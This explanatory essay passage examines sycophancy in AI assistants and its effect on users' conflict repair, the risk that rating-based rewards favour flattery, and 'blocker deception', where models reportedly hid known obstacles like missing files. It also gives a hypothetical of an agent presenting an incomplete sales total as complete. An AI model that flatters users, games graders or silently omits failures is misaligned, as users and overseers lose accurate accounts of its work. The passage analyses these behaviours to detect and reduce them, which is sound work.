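An assistant can be pleasant, responsive and satisfying to work with and still fail the person, for example through sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied this with people seeking advice about conflicts with others. Participants were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict after using a sycophantic model than after using a non-sycophantic one. Yet they rated the sycophantic model's answers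 as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This may explain the effect, though the finding is exploratory. The effect appeared across a broad range of people, so it isn't limited to those who are vulnerable or new to the technology.

This is a problem for research on collaboration, which relies heavily on user ratings. If people rate a flattering model more highly, a rise in satisfaction could mean that the model has become more helpful or merely more agreeable. Wu and colleagues partly guard against this because their reward also depends on how well the result matches a target, and praising the user can't raise that part of the score. Some of their participants also disliked easy agreement. One said the untrained model "just agreed with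 me on pretty much everything".

However, comparing a result with the user's goal does not help if the goal is the problem. Suppose Dana has quarrelled with a colleague and asks for an angry email. A model trained on this reward might ask good questions about tone and length, then write the email she had in mind. The formula gives no weight to the colleague or to how Dana will feel about the email next week. Asking "How do you think he saw it?" might count as engaging, but it would raise the score for the result only if it brought the email closer to what she already wanted.

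A model can also learn to please an AI grader. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. This is an impression from using the model in 2026, not a measurement of harm to users, but it suggests a risk for methods like CollabLLM's, in which a language model supplies part of the reward.

### Leaving out what went wrong

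An agent can also seem cooperative by handing over finished work without mentioning that something got in the way. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the company's new models failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file more often than GPT-6 Astra had. On most other alignment tests, they performed about as well as the earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the problem "blocker deception". According to Mowshowitz's summary of the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models knew about the obstacles they failed to mention.

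Suppose Dana asks an agent to total the sales from five regional files, and one of them won't open. The agent could stop and ask for a working copy, or total the other four and tell her that one region is missing. If it instead presents the four-region total as complete, Dana gets her answer sooner and sees nothing to correct, so the conversation looks smoother than if the agent had raised the problem. She may not learn about the missing region until someone else checks the figures.

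Sycophancy and silence about obstacles both make work look better than it is, but a user can do less about the silence. Someone who suspects flattery can ask for criticism or get a second opinion. Dana has no reason to ask about a fifth file if she believes the agent has read it. Delegation makes this worse, because a person who rarely edits the work has fewer chances to notice that something is missing.

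Training could encourage an agent to stay silent about missing data, just as it discourages questions. A grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that looks complete to one in which the agent admits that a region is missing. Scoring the simulated conversation that follows would help only if it continued until the user discovered the mistake, and CollabLLM's simulations stopped after two more turns. A developer could instead remove a file on purpose and reward the agent for reporting that it is missing.

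OpenAI says that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. The models were evidently able to report obstacles but often did not do so unprompted. People who use the models elsewhere can ask the agent to list everything it could not open, finish or check, although they would still be relying on the agent's own account.
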